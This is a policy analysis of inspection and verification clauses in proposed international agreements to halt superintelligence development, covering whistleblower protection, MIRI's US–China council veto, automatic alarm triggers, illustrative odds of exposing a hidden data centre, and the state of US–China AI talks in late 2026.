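Article X forbids states from punishing anyone who reports a violation in good faith, or that person's family and close associates. It also cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent such a report and requires the parties to offer asylum. The annotated draft notes that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection system protects informants from their own governments. It also cites American precedents for asylum. A 1949 law admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union.

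This clause would help most with secret training in a declared data centre, where an insider is the best source. But a government willing to break the treaty may also be willing to punish informants secretly and stop their relatives from leaving. The draft mentions incentives but does not commit to any money. According to its annotations, governments might see cash rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

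### Drafts that share power differently

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) keep many of these clauses, including the 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 inspections, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection, even one on its own territory.

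A visit that the suspect can veto lacks the main feature of a challenge inspection. Every other country would still have to admit inspectors whenever Washington and Beijing agreed, but could not demand a visit to either of them. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a few members can change the rules quickly. Other countries could join the council later.

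The agreement partly makes up for the veto. Each of the two powers would use its intelligence services to run its own verification effort, and the agreement's technical body would have to pass both of them everything it received. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any permitted training run above 10^22 FLOP. Some inspectors would therefore already be in the country when a suspicion arose, making a 24-hour deadline easier to meet. But they would be at declared sites, and the host could still keep them out of a hidden one.

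*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses MIRI's agreement as its example, notes that who verifies an agreement affects both security risks and whether governments will accept it. An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), called for a worldwide limit on the computation used to develop AI but did not settle who would verify it, leaving the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

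### Alarms in place of accusations

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from monitored computers should automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. But no state has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even against suspects without a patron. An automatic rule would remove several of the reasons states hold back, because no government would have to make the accusation.

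The proposal leaves for later the decision about which readings count as unusual. If the council made that decision, states that wanted fewer visits could vote for a high threshold, and inspections would again depend on politics. The inspectorate's staff know the data better but might be reluctant to annoy the governments that fund them. The book's treaty has a procedure for other technical limits that could be used here. Under it, the head of the agency can change a limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

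The proposal also gives no estimate of false alarms. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres and test each one's readings once a day, which makes 365,000 tests a year. If one honest reading in 10,000 looks wrong, there will be about 37 false alarms a year. If one data centre is cheating and the system has an 80% chance of noticing, only about 2% of the alarms will be genuine:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 36.5) = 0.021

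Operators could clear up most false alarms by explaining them. If explanations removed nine in ten false alarms, and no cheat explained away a real one, about 18% of the remaining alarms would be genuine, which is above the 10% threshold for allowing an inspection in the earlier example. This assumes that only one honest reading in 10,000 looks wrong, which may be hard to achieve because honest data centres vary greatly in how efficiently they use their chips. If one in 1,000 looked wrong, the figure would fall back to about 2%, even after the explanations.

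Automatic triggers also depend on sensors, which a hidden data centre would not have. The proposed network would also collect data on power grids and chip exports, but this could only show that chips are missing from declared sites, not where they are. The suspected state would also control its own grid data. Automatic triggers are therefore most useful against secret training in declared data centres.

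### The odds for a hidden data centre

The table applies the four-step chain of exposure to Article X. It splits the request into two steps because somebody has to propose an inspection and the council has to approve it. All the figures are invented and describe a concealed site with 10,000 chips. The treaty makes an unreported cluster a violation, so inspectors only have to find the chips.

| Step | Chemical-style rules | Article X | Clause that makes the difference |
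|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody suspects the site | 0.3 | 0.4 | Whistleblower protection |
| Somebody proposes an inspection | 0.1 | 0.5 | The agency's own analysis can start one |
| The council lets it go ahead | 0.95 | 0.6 | A majority must approve |
| Inspectors get in | 0.9 | 0.8 | Both states approve the inspectors |
| Inspectors find the chips | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24-hour access and searches at the exits |
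| All five | 2% | 9% | |

The improvement comes from letting the agency's analysis start an inspection. The other four changes roughly cancel out. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the IAEA could have requested a special inspection in Syria and never did. If the agency's analysis led to a proposal in only 20% of cases, the chance of exposure would be about 3%.

Changing Article X to a red-light vote, in which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, would raise the chance of catching a cheater from 9% to 14%. Also removing the suspected state's power to reject inspectors would raise it to 15%. If states tracked chips from the factory as well, and this raised the chance of suspicion from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of catching a cheater would reach 23%. That would be enough to deter a government that would gain 1 by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught, because cheating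 is not worthwhile for it when the chance of being caught is above 20%.

Under MIRI's agreement, a guilty United States or China could veto the inspection, so inspectors would have no chance of exposing it. If the other power treated a veto as proof of guilt, the chance of exposure would depend only on the first two steps. With the Article X figures, it would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The veto would then do little to protect a violator. But an honest government might also use it to protect military secrets, and its rival would wrongly conclude that it had cheated.

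The gain from cheating matters as much as the chance of exposure. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage might put the gain at 10 instead of 1, and deterring it would then require a 71% chance of its being caught and punished. The annotated draft describes a race to superintelligence as "lose-lose", because the winner would be destroyed too. A government that believes this has little reason to cheat. Inspections matter most for governments that are unsure, or that think their own engineers could control a superintelligence.

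### Objections and replies

Great powers may refuse such inspections. American law lets the President turn away chemical weapons inspectors. But the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to challenge inspections after three years. The veto MIRI proposes makes acceptance easier, but it gives up the right to inspect the two countries that lead in AI. A bilateral quota might be a better deal for them. Each could demand up to 20 visits a year to the other without a vote, knowing that the other would respond to abuse in kind.

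Spying is a serious problem for both drafts because neither includes detailed rules on managed access. MIRI's draft adds a difficulty for other countries, because inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, including inspection results. One reply to the concern about spying is that counting chips at a hidden site would reveal little. But checking what the chips in a declared data centre had done would reveal much more, and the drafts leave the protection of that information to later work.

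A cheat might also finish training before inspectors arrive. MIRI's agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. With chips working at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that limit, 1,000 would need 29 days, and 10,000 would need three days. A suspect could have seven days if it must explain itself before the inspection. After the run is over, inspectors can still establish that the cluster is illegal, but they may not recover the model.

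The low limit provides some margin. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the scale of many recent models, and a run 100 times larger would take the same 10,000 chips more than nine months. But they estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after four years a three-day run could match one that originally needed 81 times as much computation. Their agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

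The book's treaty provides for penalties, which answers the objection that a finding has no force without them. The council can order a violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions, and Article XII allows states to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort. The danger is more that states will use force too soon. A state may act on "credible evidence" without inspecting the site first and, in an emergency, without trying sanctions. The council reviews the decision only afterwards. A false tip could then lead to an air strike that destroys whatever inspectors would have examined, as the strikes on Barzah partly did. The threat of force may also not be believable against a nuclear power. The inspection clause would be more valuable if states had to request an inspection before using force, unless the delay itself would be dangerous.

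### Political prospects in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not publicly about inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China kept the term AI. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on training or visits to data centres.

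On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the talks to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods requires much less trust than letting a rival count one's chips.

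Nine days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Inspectors would find it very hard to check whether either country was keeping such a promise.

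MIRI's summary of its agreement proposes that governments adopt it in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials, disclose what their most important systems can do and warn each other of major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test verification together. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has announced that it will give notice of training runs. The talks have also not produced a joint trial inspection like the one Britain and Norway held for nuclear warheads.

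In response to doubts about political will, MIRI argues that it can appear suddenly, for example after an alarming accident. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states may be more willing to agree to rules they can check. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. Governments could therefore start without a treaty by practising inspections at their own sites, as Britain did before the Chemical Weapons Convention.

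The dispute over chips is a more immediate obstacle, because any inspection system would require the United States and China to share information about chips. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
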